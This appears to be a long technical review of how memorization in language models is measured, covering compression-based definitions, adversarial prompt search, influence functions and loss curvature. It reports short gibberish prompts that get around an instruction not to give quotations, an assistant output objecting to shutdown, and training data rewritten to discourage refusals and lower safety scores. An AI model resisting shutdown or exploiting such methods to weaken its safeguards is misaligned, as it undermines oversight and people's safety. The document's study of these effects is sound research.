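Ideally, "bits needed" would mean the length of the shortest computer program that outputs x, but no algorithm can compute this length for every text. An ordinary compression program finds no pattern in the first million digits of pi, yet a short program can print them, and no general method can rule out a similarly short program for other random-looking texts. Nobody knows the exact process that produces English either.

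Morris and colleagues therefore use code lengths in place of shortest programs, and a second language model, the reference, in place of the process:

memorized bits(x) = bits for x under the reference − bits for x under the model (or 0 if this is negative)

If the reference needs 150 bits for a sentence and the model needs 40, the model has memorized 110 bits of it.

### Capacity on random data

With random data, the right reference is known exactly. If every token is drawn independently and with equal probability, there is nothing general to learn, and no model can do better than a uniform guess on a sequence it has not stored. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the test with sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits, so each sequence takes 704. A model that encodes a training sequence in 104 bits must have stored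 the other 600.

Morris and colleagues trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters (weights) on increasingly large sets of random sequences. The number of stored bits rose with the size of the set and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, which they take to be the models' capacity. Doubling each parameter's precision from 16 to 32 bits of computer memory raised the capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra precision did not add capacity. They also trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, using the largest to check predictions about membership inference. The version presented at ICML in 2026, *How much can language models memorize?*, keeps the figure of 3.6.

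Other experiments suggest that the figure depends on the set-up. Tan and colleagues measured 3.95 bits per parameter when they trained all 2.2 million weights of a model. After a sixteenth of the training time, the figure was only 3.04, so a short experiment can underestimate capacity. They also tested LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays unchanged. These stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, depending partly on where in the network they were attached. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.78 bits per parameter for a family of small networks that memorized random labels.

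Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier experiments tuned the training settings too little and showed models each item too few times. They trained small models on up to 49,920 random facts, showing each fact up to 40,000 times. The number of facts a model could memorize grew exponentially with its width, the length of the vectors it uses to represent tokens. This growth is compatible with a fixed number of bits per parameter, because the comparison with width leaves out the table that holds one vector for each token, which made up 99% of the parameters at the largest dataset size. Counting all parameters, the models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on the six largest datasets, close to the 2 bits that Allen-Zhu and Li found earlier with invented biographies.

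### What happens when the data exceed capacity

Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary web text. As they enlarged the dataset, unintended memorization rose until it reached the models' capacity, then fell as the models began to generalize. A plausible explanation is that a model can lower its loss by storing every text if they all fit, but otherwise does better to learn patterns that help with many texts at once. Even models trained on far more text than they could hold memorized some passages, especially ones with rare words.

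Wang and colleagues dispute the idea that models memorize first and generalize only when they run out of room. In their artificial language, perfect knowledge of the grammar shortens the code for a sentence from 35.44 bits to 20.93. Their models' code lengths moved towards 20.93 bits from the start of training, and the larger models began to store particular sentences only later.

The two results are compatible because the experiments varied different things. Wang and colleagues followed individual models during training, while Morris and colleagues compared models trained on datasets of different sizes. A model may well learn general patterns first and still end up mostly memorizing if its dataset is small and training continues long enough.

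### Room for 96,000 novels

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters would hold

8,000,000,000 × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits

Suppose a novel is 100,000 tokens long and a reference model needs 3 bits for each token. Storing the novel then takes 300,000 bits beyond what the reference model can predict, so the model's capacity of 28.8 billion bits is enough for 96,000 such novels.

This extrapolates to a model 400 times larger than the largest one in the random-data experiments, and assumes that the model uses all its capacity for novels. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the space available for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the number of parameters, partly because structured knowledge takes up much of a model's capacity. The paper argues for this as a modelling assumption and doesn't measure it, but it suggests that 96,000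 is closer to an upper limit than an estimate.

The training method also affects how much of a model's capacity goes to particular examples. Tan and colleagues taught the same adapter three-digit addition with supervised training, which shows the model the correct answers, and with GRPO, which only rewards the model's own answers. The resulting adapters were equally accurate, but the supervised one stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples. When the training data contained secret two-digit numbers, the supervised adapter stored 92% of the secret bits and the GRPO adapter stored none.

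At 16 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model's whole file contains 128 billion bits. If the model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is less than a hundredth of a bit per token. So regardless of the 3.6 figure, it can't have stored most of that text word for word unless the text was extremely repetitive. It could still have stored any particular novel in full.

### The shortest prompt that produces a text

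Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, also define memorization through compression, but they count tokens and do without a reference model. Their adversarial compression ratio is

ratio = tokens in the text ÷ tokens in the shortest prompt that makes the model output it exactly

The model uses greedy decoding, and a text from the training data counts as memorized if the ratio is above 1. A 24-token quotation that a 6-token prompt can produce has a ratio of 4. The definition allows any prompt, but asking the model to repeat a sentence doesn't make that sentence count as memorized, because a prompt that contains the sentence is longer than the sentence.

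The shortest prompts are often gibberish. A search program begins with five random tokens and keeps changing them to make the target text more probable. If it succeeds, it tries again with one token fewer, and if it fails, it tries with five more. In one case, the researchers added the fragment "Iron imper" to a request for a famous quote, and Llama 2 7B produced a particular quotation about imperfection. Telling the model never to give famous quotes stopped it from answering the ordinary request, but a similarly short fragment still made it produce the quotation.

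By this test, Pythia 1.4B had memorized some sentences from Wikipedia and almost half of a set of famous quotations. The researchers never found a prompt shorter than the text for strings of random tokens or for sentences from news articles published after the models were trained.

The search can miss short prompts, so a low ratio is weak evidence that a model has not memorized a text. A high ratio isn't conclusive either, because a prompt token can carry much more information than a token of ordinary prose. Ten tokens chosen freely from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry 156 bits, enough to specify a 50-token passage at 3 bits per token. A ratio of 5 is therefore possible in principle for a text the model has never seen. The results on recent news suggest that the search's ratios for unseen text are far below 5, but a better search might approach it.

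The counting sequence is a more direct counterexample to the test. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that "count from 1 to 1000" is a tiny prompt for a very long output, but they set such cases aside because they are mainly interested in creative works. They also suggest that the threshold could be the compression achieved by another language model known not to have trained on the text. That would correct for predictable text, but the test would again need a reference model.

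### When accuracy requires storing irrelevant detail

These measurements don't show whether a model needs to store so much. Brown and colleagues extended Feldman's long-tail argument from labels to whole examples and constructed tasks that no model can do accurately without storing irrelevant details.

In one of these tasks, each example is a string of d bits from one of many groups. Each group has its own small set of positions where every string has the same fixed values, and the remaining bits are random. The learner receives n labelled examples and must then identify the group a new string belongs to.

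Suppose the strings have 10,000 bits and a group fixes 300 of them. The learner has seen one string from this group and can't tell which 300 positions matter. A new string from the same group should match the old one at about 5,150 positions (the 300 fixed ones and half of the other 9,700), while an unrelated string should match at about 5,000, give or take 50. A learner that keeps the whole string can usually tell the two apart. If it keeps only 1,000 positions, the expected difference shrinks to 15 matches, about the size of the random variation. The learner therefore has to store nearly the whole string, although 97% of the bits are irrelevant.

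The general result is

I(X; M | P) = Ω(nd)

The left-hand side is the information that the model M contains about the dataset X beyond what someone would already know from the true distribution P. This is the ideal form of unintended memorization. The right-hand side means at least a fixed fraction of the n × d bits in the dataset. The result holds for any learning algorithm whose accuracy is close to the best possible, provided that many groups appear only once in the data.

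More data can remove the need for this memorization. With a second string from the group, the learner can rule out every position where the two differ, about half of the irrelevant ones. After ten strings, only about 19 of the 9,700 would remain. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) showed that the required memorization for Brown and colleagues' task falls exponentially with the number of examples per group. For Gaussian (bell-shaped) groups with different centres, it falls only in proportion to d/n, where n is now the number of examples from one group. They also found simple algorithms that need little more memorization than this minimum in each case.

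Brown and colleagues left largely open whether anyone could recover the stored examples from the model. Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, answered that question for one standard class of problems. For any algorithm that is accurate on every data distribution in the class, there is some distribution on which an efficient attacker can recover a fixed fraction of the training examples exactly. But the attacker designs the distribution for that algorithm and knows its parameters, which someone probing a commercial language model could not do.

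A model may also have to store more information if it must support deleting training examples later. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, give the example of a learner that separates negative numbers from positive ones by storing only the smallest positive example. If that example must be deleted, the correct replacement is the next smallest, which the learner has discarded. To handle deletions of up to m examples without going back to the data, the learner must store roughly m times as much information.

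All these proofs concern simplified problems. Feldman and colleagues argue that predicting the next token involves similar problems, because many kinds of context are rare and a model sees only a few examples of each rare kind. This seems right, but Brown and colleagues' proof assumes that the groups are unrelated. In real language, a model can use what it has learned from common contexts to work out which details of a rare one matter. The theorems make it plausible that language models need to store some irrelevant detail, but they don't show how much.

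### Dependence on the reference model

The proofs can separate memorization from generalization exactly, because they define the true distribution. For English, the division depends on the choice of reference model. Suppose a model needs 50 bits to encode the famous 500-token first page of a novel. The table gives invented but realistic results for three reference models.

| Reference | Bits it needs for the page | Bits counted as memorized |
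|---|---|---|
| Even guesses among 50,000 tokens | 7,805 | 7,755 |
| A language model that never trained on the page | 1,500 | 1,450 |
| A language model trained on many sites that quote the page | 60 | 10 |

With the first reference, all knowledge of English counts as memorization. The second comes closest to measuring stored wording. The third makes the famous page look almost unmemorized because the reference has memorized it too. For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues used as their reference a large model trained on the wider collection from which they had drawn the training texts. This suits their aim of measuring what is specific to one dataset, but it will tend to miss wording that is common in the whole collection, such as the licence header, because the reference can memorize that wording too, as it did with the famous page.

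A reference can also be too weak. *TRAP* describes an experiment in which small models learned to give job applicants' portal numbers, each calculated from six details in the applicant's file by an unstated rule. The models learned the rule when it was easy and memorized almost nothing, but when it was hard they linked the numbers to the applicants' names instead. A reference that could not learn the rule would predict the numbers no better than chance, so if a better model did learn it, the bits that model saved by calculating the numbers would be counted as memorized.

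With a suitable reference, the method gets the two clearest test cases right. A reference that can count can encode the counting sequence in very few bits, so the method treats almost none of it as memorized. A stored string of 20 random digits scores about 66 bits against any reference that has not seen it.

A model's capacity is very weak evidence of how much of a particular book it stores. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 70B would have room for 840,000 novels of the size assumed above, but the 200-book study extracted nearly all of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from it and hardly any of *Sandman Slim*. To measure how much of one book a model stores, we would have to compare its code length for that book with a reference model's, which requires token probabilities and a reference model known not to have trained on the book.

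Even then, the total can be ambiguous. Suppose a model saves 10,000 bits on a novel of 100,000 tokens. It may have stored about 3,300 tokens word for word, saving 3 bits on each, and learned nothing about the rest. Or it may have learned the characters' names and the author's favourite phrases from reviews and other books, saving a tenth of a bit per token throughout. Plotting the savings token by token would help distinguish these cases, since stored passages should appear as long runs where the model needs almost no bits and the reference still needs many.

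## Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how much each training text contributed to a particular output, which a count of stored bits cannot show. Each text's score approximates its leave-one-out effect, the change in the output if developers retrained the model without that text, but requires no retraining. Some researchers also use the highest-scoring texts as evidence of whether a model recited something or applied a general skill.

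### From leaving out an example to a formula

Statisticians have used influence functions since the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) sets out the derivation, which assumes that training has found the weights that minimize average loss over n examples.

1. Each example's loss has a gradient, which records how fast that loss changes as each weight increases. At the minimum, the n gradients average to zero.
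2. Add ε times the loss on one example, z, to the average loss. A small positive ε makes z count for more, and ε = −1/n removes it.
3. The minimum then shifts by some amount Δ. For a small shift, the average gradient changes by HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix that records the curvature of the average loss. The total gradient must be zero at the new minimum, so HΔ + ε∇L(z) ≈ 0, which gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z).
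4. The shift changes the loss on a query q, the output under investigation, by about ∇L(q)ᵀΔ.

Setting ε = −1/n gives

loss on q without z − loss on q with z ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(q)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

The right-hand side multiplies the query gradient, the inverse Hessian and the training-example gradient. If the result is positive, removing z would make q less probable, so training on z helped the model produce q. Researchers usually drop the factor 1/n, since it is the same for every training text.

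We can check the formula by hand on a simple model, the mean of a few numbers. The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4, which is the value of θ that minimizes the average of the losses ½(θ − z)². At θ = 4, the gradient for the number 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and the curvature is 1. The formula predicts that removing 10 will shift the mean by ¼ × 1 × (−6) = −1.5, from 4 to 2.5. The true mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. The estimated shift is too small because it uses the curvature of all four losses, when only three quarters of that curvature remains after the removal (−1.5 ÷ ¾ = −2). This error shrinks as the dataset grows, and with a million numbers it would be about one part in a million.

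Now suppose the query is a new number, 1. With the mean at 4, the loss on this query is ½(4 − 1)² = 4.5 and its gradient is 3, so the formula predicts that removing 10 will change the loss by 3 × (−1.5) = −4.5. The actual change is −4, from 4.5 to 0.5. The negative sign means that training on 10 made the model worse at predicting 1.

In a model with many weights, the curvature also affects which texts rank highest. Suppose the query and a training text both have a gradient of 1 on each of two weights, and the curvature is 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second. The first weight adds 1 ÷ 10 = 0.1 to the score and the second adds 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10. High curvature means that a small change to the weight would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the training data, so a single text can hardly move that weight.

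### Approximating the curvature

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues computed influence scores for models with up to 52 billion weights. The full Hessian of the largest model, with about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, would be far too large to store or invert, so researchers use approximations.

Plain gradient similarity ignores curvature. It multiplies the query gradient directly by the training-example gradient, as though every weight had a curvature of 1.

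Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues introduced another method, TrackStar, in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025). It compresses every gradient with random projections, which roughly preserve the dot products between gradients. It then measures which components of the compressed gradients tend to be large together and scales those down, especially those that most queries share. Finally, it rescales all gradients to the same length so that a few texts with unusually large gradients can't dominate every ranking.

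K-FAC, which researchers also use to edit memorized text out of a model's weights, approximates the curvature itself:

1. It treats each weight matrix separately and ignores interactions between layers.
2. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of two lists of numbers: the activations entering the layer and the loss gradients at its output. K-FAC assumes that the two vary independently.
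3. It records how the activations vary together in one small matrix, A, and how the output gradients vary together in another, S.
4. It inverts A and S separately, which is equivalent to inverting the large matrix that they jointly represent.

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the exact curvature matrix has 16 trillion entries, while A and S together have 17 million. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but remeasures the curvature along each one, which partly corrects for the independence assumption.

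Even with these shortcuts, researchers have to compute a gradient for every training text they consider. Doing this for an entire training set would take about as much compute as training the model, so they usually score only a sample.

Details of the computation can change the results considerably. On a small set of test queries, Sindlinger and colleagues found that K-FAC and EK-FAC ranked training sentences almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. But when they compressed the queries as Grosse and colleagues had, the resulting rankings had correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with those from their other versions.

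### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that one set of weights is best, that training reaches it, and that the loss curves upward in every direction around it. Large networks violate all three assumptions. For example, if a model's predictions depend only on the sum of two weights, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount changes nothing. The curvature in that direction is zero, so inverting the Hessian would mean dividing by zero. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the loss may still curve downward in some directions.

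K-FAC and EK-FAC avoid these problems by replacing the Hessian with a related matrix that has no negative curvature and adding a small positive constant to it (damping). However, this changes what the score estimates. As Grosse and colleagues recount, Bae and colleagues (2022) divided the error of influence functions into five parts and found that most of it came from three of them, all due to the failed assumptions. They argued that the damped formula approximates a local adjustment, in which the weights start at their final trained values and move to change the loss on z, with a penalty for moving far or changing the model's other predictions. A model retrained from scratch without z could end up with very different weights.

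Grosse and colleagues therefore tested EK-FAC against this local adjustment, and EK-FAC matched it better than gradient similarity did. They didn't test how well the local adjustment reflects what a model learns from a text during training, and they expect it to miss events such as a large reorganization of the network.

Even a perfect estimate of the leave-one-out effect would have the same problems as retraining without a single text. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the effect varies between training runs and can miss what a group of texts, such as the copies of a famous page, contributes together.

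Other methods avoid some of these assumptions by following the training run step by step. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026), Deng, Hu and colleagues compared their estimates with the result of repeating the run with one example removed from one step. Existing methods assumed plain gradient descent, but most developers use AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight and carries information from earlier steps. Accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation with the true effects from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 and from 0.33 to 0.67 for Llama 3.2 1B, at the lowest learning rates tested. At a learning rate twelve times higher, the correlation for Llama fell to 0.28. In smaller networks, the estimates were also worse for examples from early in the run. Both findings suggest the method will be less reliable for the long training runs that produce a language model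 than for brief fine-tuning.

### The argument from influence to abstraction

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe two extremes. A model that retrieves a stored answer should depend heavily on a few documents that contain it. A model that applies a general method should draw on many documents that are only abstractly related to the question, each of which contributes a little to many different questions. To infer abstraction from influence scores in this way, one needs two premises:

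- High scores identify the texts that the output depends on.
- Recitation depends on a few texts with matching words, whereas abstraction depends on many texts with a related meaning.

The premise about recitation and abstraction combines two contrasts that don't always match. Judging only by how many texts share the influence would mistake the licence header for abstraction, because it has thousands of copies, and a card game's rules for recitation, because they were learned from a single document.

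### Larger models and more abstract matches

Grosse and colleagues compared models of four sizes. For each output, they searched for the training texts that most influenced it. The table describes some of the texts they found for the smallest and largest models.

| Output | 810 million weights | 52 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| An AI assistant objects to being shut down | History of Anglican churches "existing under their own authority" | Scene from a novel in which a lonely computer asks its crew to stay |
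| Solution to a word problem about selling clips | Legal document about clips in an elevator accident | Explanation of how to average numbers of friends |
| Joke account of Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | Post about the rock band Nickelback, which the joke mentions | Satirical article about Brexit |
| Search algorithm with uninformative variable names | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | The same algorithm in another programming language |

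The smaller model's texts mostly share words with the output, while the larger model's texts share its topic or method. The researchers selected these examples and skipped some higher-ranking texts, including many whose influence came from only a few tokens. But the pattern also appeared outside the table. For the Bieber joke, the smaller model's top 50 texts all contained keywords from the joke, whereas the larger model's top 50 included parodies and fake news.

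Translations provide better evidence, because an English text shares almost no words with a Korean or Turkish one. The researchers took the English texts that most influenced two English outputs and measured how much the same texts influenced translations of those outputs. This influence was negligible in the smallest model and increased with model size.

Grosse and colleagues also checked whether the method could detect recitation. They chose six famous passages that the model could complete, and the 100 most influential texts for each contained nearly identical passages. So matching words do appear when a model recites, but they appear in many texts. For the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*, the top score was 0.009, which means one more copy of that text would make the model's completion about 0.9% more probable. The sentence presumably occurs so often in the training data that no single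 copy has much effect.

This weakens one of their arguments. They found that the influence on the assistant's typical answers was spread over many texts, with none dominating, and took this as evidence that the model was not reciting a handful of texts. But the influence on a widely copied sentence can be spread out in the same way. Their other evidence is more convincing. They looked for copied sentences and paragraphs among the texts that shared the most words with the assistant's answers, and found no clear cases apart from famous quotations and passages chosen to test memorization.

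The researchers also found that word order had a surprisingly large effect. They made up a fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured how much various artificial training sentences would help a model complete "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was". Sentences that put the office before the name had a large influence, even when reworded. "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" had much less influence. Deleting the office from this sentence didn't change its influence, so what influence it had came from the name alone.

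Even in the largest model, a text's influence depended on the order of its parts. When the model translated from English into Mandarin, texts with an English sentence followed by its Mandarin translation were influential, but putting the translation first reduced their influence by at least a factor of ten. If a model learned a fact as a relation between two things, it should be able to learn it from either order. The result suggests that a text can help a model answer rephrased versions of a question without teaching it the fact in both directions.

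### Procedures and facts

Ruis and colleagues compared reasoning with factual recall in two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. For each model, they scored 5 million documents sampled from the training data against 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions asked for simple calculations such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, or the solution to a linear equation.

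A document that influenced one reasoning question usually had a similar influence on other questions of the same type with different numbers. This correlation was especially clear for questions about slopes. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. Most control questions that resembled the reasoning questions but required no reasoning didn't show it either. Similar wording therefore can't explain most of the effect, though shared formatting explained some of it.

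The researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question, the top 0.01% of the sample, for the answer. For factual questions, these documents included it 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Documents outside the top 500 did contain steps of the answers to 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions. For 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and all 20 with the larger one, the top 100 documents included code or mathematics that showed how to calculate a slope.

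In the larger model, the top documents made up a slightly larger share of the total influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones. This was unexpected, because influence should be more concentrated for factual questions if recall depends on a few documents and reasoning on many. As an explanation, Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times before memorizing it. They also warn that the difference may be noise, since the top document for the question with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to that question.

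The sample contained only 2.5 billion tokens, so it could have missed rare documents on which the models relied heavily for reasoning. The researchers consider this unlikely because the documents they found were relevant and influenced different questions in similar ways. That consistency is better evidence of a general method than the missing answers are, because a model that had stored the answer to each slope question separately would not be expected to rely on the same documents for all of them.

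### Texts that state a fact and texts that influence it

When a model completes "Jacques-Louis David was born in the city of" with "Paris", the most influential text would ideally say where David was born. Chang and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to test how well TrackStar finds texts that state a fact. TrackStar did better than earlier gradient methods but worse than BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use the model and favours texts sharing rare words with the query.

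Chang and colleagues give several reasons. Texts that state a fact usually contain the same names as the query, which makes the task ideal for keyword search. TrackStar also estimates influence imperfectly. But part of the difference may be real, because a text can make an answer more probable without stating the fact. For example, an article that often mentions Paris could make "Paris" a more likely answer to any question about a French painter's birthplace.

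A text that supports an answer did not necessarily cause it. BM25 found supporting texts more reliably than influence scores did, but that doesn't mean the scores are wrong about causes. The texts that supported an answer and those that caused it overlapped more as models improved.

### A test with filtered training data

To find out whether influential texts have the property that matters for an output, researchers need to know which texts taught the model that property. Sindlinger and colleagues determined this by removing the relevant sentences and retraining the models. They used GPT-2-style models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens and tested four grammatical patterns and a set of facts.

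Each grammar question paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and a model passed if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability. The other patterns concerned words that usually need a negation (like "anymore"), expressions like "there are few cars", and word order in questions. After the researchers removed the sentences containing words like "anymore", the largest model's accuracy on that pattern fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy on word order in questions fell from 58.7% to 44.5%.

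Facts were harder to remove. The researchers deleted every sentence that named both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with sentences that named only one half if it was uncommon. A model trained on Wikipedia had answered correctly on 20.5% of the 3,221 facts that its training data covered well, or about 660. The retrained model got 261 of these wrong, but it got some others right for the first time, partly because the deletions had removed competing answers, so the total fell by only 3.2 percentage points. The original model apparently learned most of its facts at least partly from sentences that didn't link the two names, although the filter may have missed some that did.

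Sindlinger and colleagues then examined only the questions that the original model got right and the retrained one got wrong. For each question, they ranked training sentences by how much more each sentence influenced the correct version than the incorrect one, and counted how many of the top ten contained the pattern or fact. The table gives the best result among gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC.

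| Target | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | up to 86% |
| Question word order and words like "anymore" | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself" | 30% |
| Facts, model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text | up to 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | up to 26% |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar did best on facts, while gradient similarity was consistently the worst. Keyword search scored 100% on "himself" and "herself", where the correct and incorrect sentences differ only in that word. For "himself" and words like "anymore", the influence scores worked well only when the researchers compared the correct sentence with the incorrect one. Someone investigating an ordinary output would first have to write a suitable alternative, which requires already knowing what to look for.

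Many of the other influential sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". In similar work cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that removing the most influential sentences of this indirect kind reduced accuracy more than removing random ones, so at least some of the indirect influence is real.

The influential sentences for facts are harder to interpret. With K-FAC and the Wikipedia model, only 19% of the top-ten sentences contained both halves of the fact, and 66% contained just one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These probably ranked highly because the method scales all gradients to the same length, so a single name in a very short text has a large effect on the gradient.

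This is the most direct test of influence functions on pretraining data so far, but it used small models and trained each one only once. The researchers also chose patterns that they expected to depend on identifiable sentences, so the scores may be less accurate for broader skills.

### Influence on a concept

The choice of query may be one reason why influential texts so often share words with the output. The standard formula asks what would make one exact sequence of tokens more probable, and any text with the same words can do that. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, therefore replaced the loss on the output with the activation of a concept inside the model:

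concept score = ∇(v · a)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

Here, a is the list of activations at one layer, and v is a direction in those activations that corresponds to a trait, such as malice. The product v · a measures how strongly the trait is active.

In one example, a model gave violent advice about revenge in an answer that also mentioned privacy and free speech. Standard influence functions traced the answer to training texts about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while the concept version traced it to texts about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

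Kowal and colleagues tested both methods on four fine-tuning datasets in which half the examples contained bad medical advice, insecure code, extreme opinions or mathematical mistakes. Fine-tuning on such data can also make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. The researchers removed the examples with the highest scores, retrained the model and had another language model rate how malicious its answers were. Both methods reduced the ratings, and Concept Influence reduced them more on all four datasets.

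These results suggest that word overlap among influential texts can come from how researchers pose the query, so it doesn't necessarily mean the model was reciting. The concept version can't provide independent evidence of abstraction either, because the researchers choose the abstract trait in advance and then look for texts that promote it.

Removing the right texts doesn't require a good estimate of influence. The simplest method in the study, which only measured how strongly each training text activated the trait, was about twenty times faster and gave the best results on a dataset of real conversations. A model trained on only the 5% of examples that this method rated safest followed instructions as well as a model trained on all of them, and its malice rating was 0.8 instead of about 2.3.

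### Deleting, repeating and rewriting influential examples

If influence scores estimate the effect of removing a text, deleting the highest-scoring examples should change a model more than deleting random ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues tested this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) by fine-tuning four models with 1 to 7 billion weights. Their main target was abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They selected 2.5% of the training examples by influence and either deleted them, counted them twice or rewrote their responses. Each time, they retrained the model, keeping the rest of the data in the same order.

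Deleting examples or counting them twice had weak effects, sometimes in the opposite direction from the prediction, and varying the number of times they were counted produced no consistent pattern. Rewriting the responses to encourage or discourage abstention had much larger effects, which were also larger than those from rewriting random examples.

The experiment was repeated with refusals of harmful requests, using OLMo 2 7B. The table shows scores on HarmBench, one of several safety tests. Higher scores are safer, and the unmodified model scored 0.841. The "influential" examples are those that should have made the model refuse more.

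| Change to the examples | Influential | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Count twice | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the influential examples reduced safety less than deleting random ones, and counting the influential examples twice made the model slightly less safe. But rewriting them to discourage refusal reduced safety much more than rewriting random examples the same way.

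Luo and colleagues conclude that influence functions find good places to intervene even when reweighting the examples has little effect. This seems right, but the formula is meant to estimate the effect of reweighting. Rewriting an example about refusing requests is an effective way to teach the opposite behaviour, whether or not the model needed that example to learn to refuse. The rewriting results therefore show that high-scoring examples are relevant, but the deletion results cast doubt on whether the model depended on them.

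Luo and colleagues' results conflict with those of Kowal and colleagues and with a test by Ruis and colleagues, in which removing influential fine-tuning examples reduced a model's accuracy more than removing random ones. Redundancy may explain part of the disagreement. Kowal and colleagues removed large shares of datasets in which half of the examples taught the unwanted behaviour. Luo and colleagues removed only 2.5% of their data, so the remaining examples may have taught the same behaviour.

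*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effects of removing a document, giving it more weight and replacing part of the training data must be estimated separately. The paper also describes an experiment by Coalson and colleagues (2025) on toxic language in a small Pythia model. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest influence reduced toxicity by at most 10%. The document scores had mixed toxic passages with isolated words in harmless text and common words like "the". The researchers then suppressed the influence of selected clusters of tokens instead, about 2% of the total, and toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level.

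### Which premise the evidence supports

The evidence only partly supports the idea that high scores identify the texts an output depends on. High-scoring texts are relevant more often than by chance, and removing large groups of them can change a model's behaviour. But nobody has shown that a high score for a single pretraining text means the model needed that text. An influence score would therefore be poor evidence that a particular novel caused a particular output.

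There is less support for the premise that recitation depends on a few texts and abstraction on many. Reciting a famous quotation depends on many copies of it, and influence was, if anything, slightly more concentrated for Ruis and colleagues' reasoning questions than for their factual ones. There is more support, mainly from the famous passages and the translation test, for the claim that recitation depends on texts with matching words and abstraction on texts with related meaning. The best sign of abstraction is that the same texts influence answers to many different questions that require the same method.

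That sign could help show whether a model has memorized the counting sequence or learned its rule. The most influential texts for counting from 1 to 1000 would probably be other lists of numbers, which share its words, so a single ranking would make the output look recited. If the same texts also helped the model count from 48,317, a number few of them contain, that would suggest it had learned a rule.

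A retold plot is neither memorized expression nor learned abstraction. A model could have learned the story from one novel and a few reviews, and its retelling would share their meaning but few of their words. The influential texts would look abstractly related to the output even if the model had taken every event from a single book.

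## Memorization in the weights

Some researchers use influence functions to connect an output to training texts. Others have looked for the weights that let a model recite a passage. If those weights did nothing else, deleting them would leave the model's general abilities intact. Some experiments suggest that stored text can be separated in this way, while others suggest that a model recites using largely the same mechanisms it uses to write anything else.

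These models are stacks of layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention part contains several heads, each of which determines how much information to take from each earlier token. The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), uses large weight matrices to process the information at each token separately.

### Sharp for one passage, flat on average

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used the curvature of the loss to look for stored text. Earlier studies had found sharp curvature around individual memorized examples. When a model has stored a passage exactly, a small change to the weights that recall depends on can break the recall and sharply raise the loss on that passage, while general rules tend to survive such changes.

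One direction in the weights can be sharper than another for a single passage but flatter when curvature is averaged over many passages. Suppose that moving the weights in one direction affects only one passage in a million, with a curvature of 1,000 for that passage and 0 for the rest. Its average curvature is 0.001. Another direction belongs to a general mechanism and has a curvature of 1 for every passage, so its average is also 1, a thousand times higher than the first direction's.

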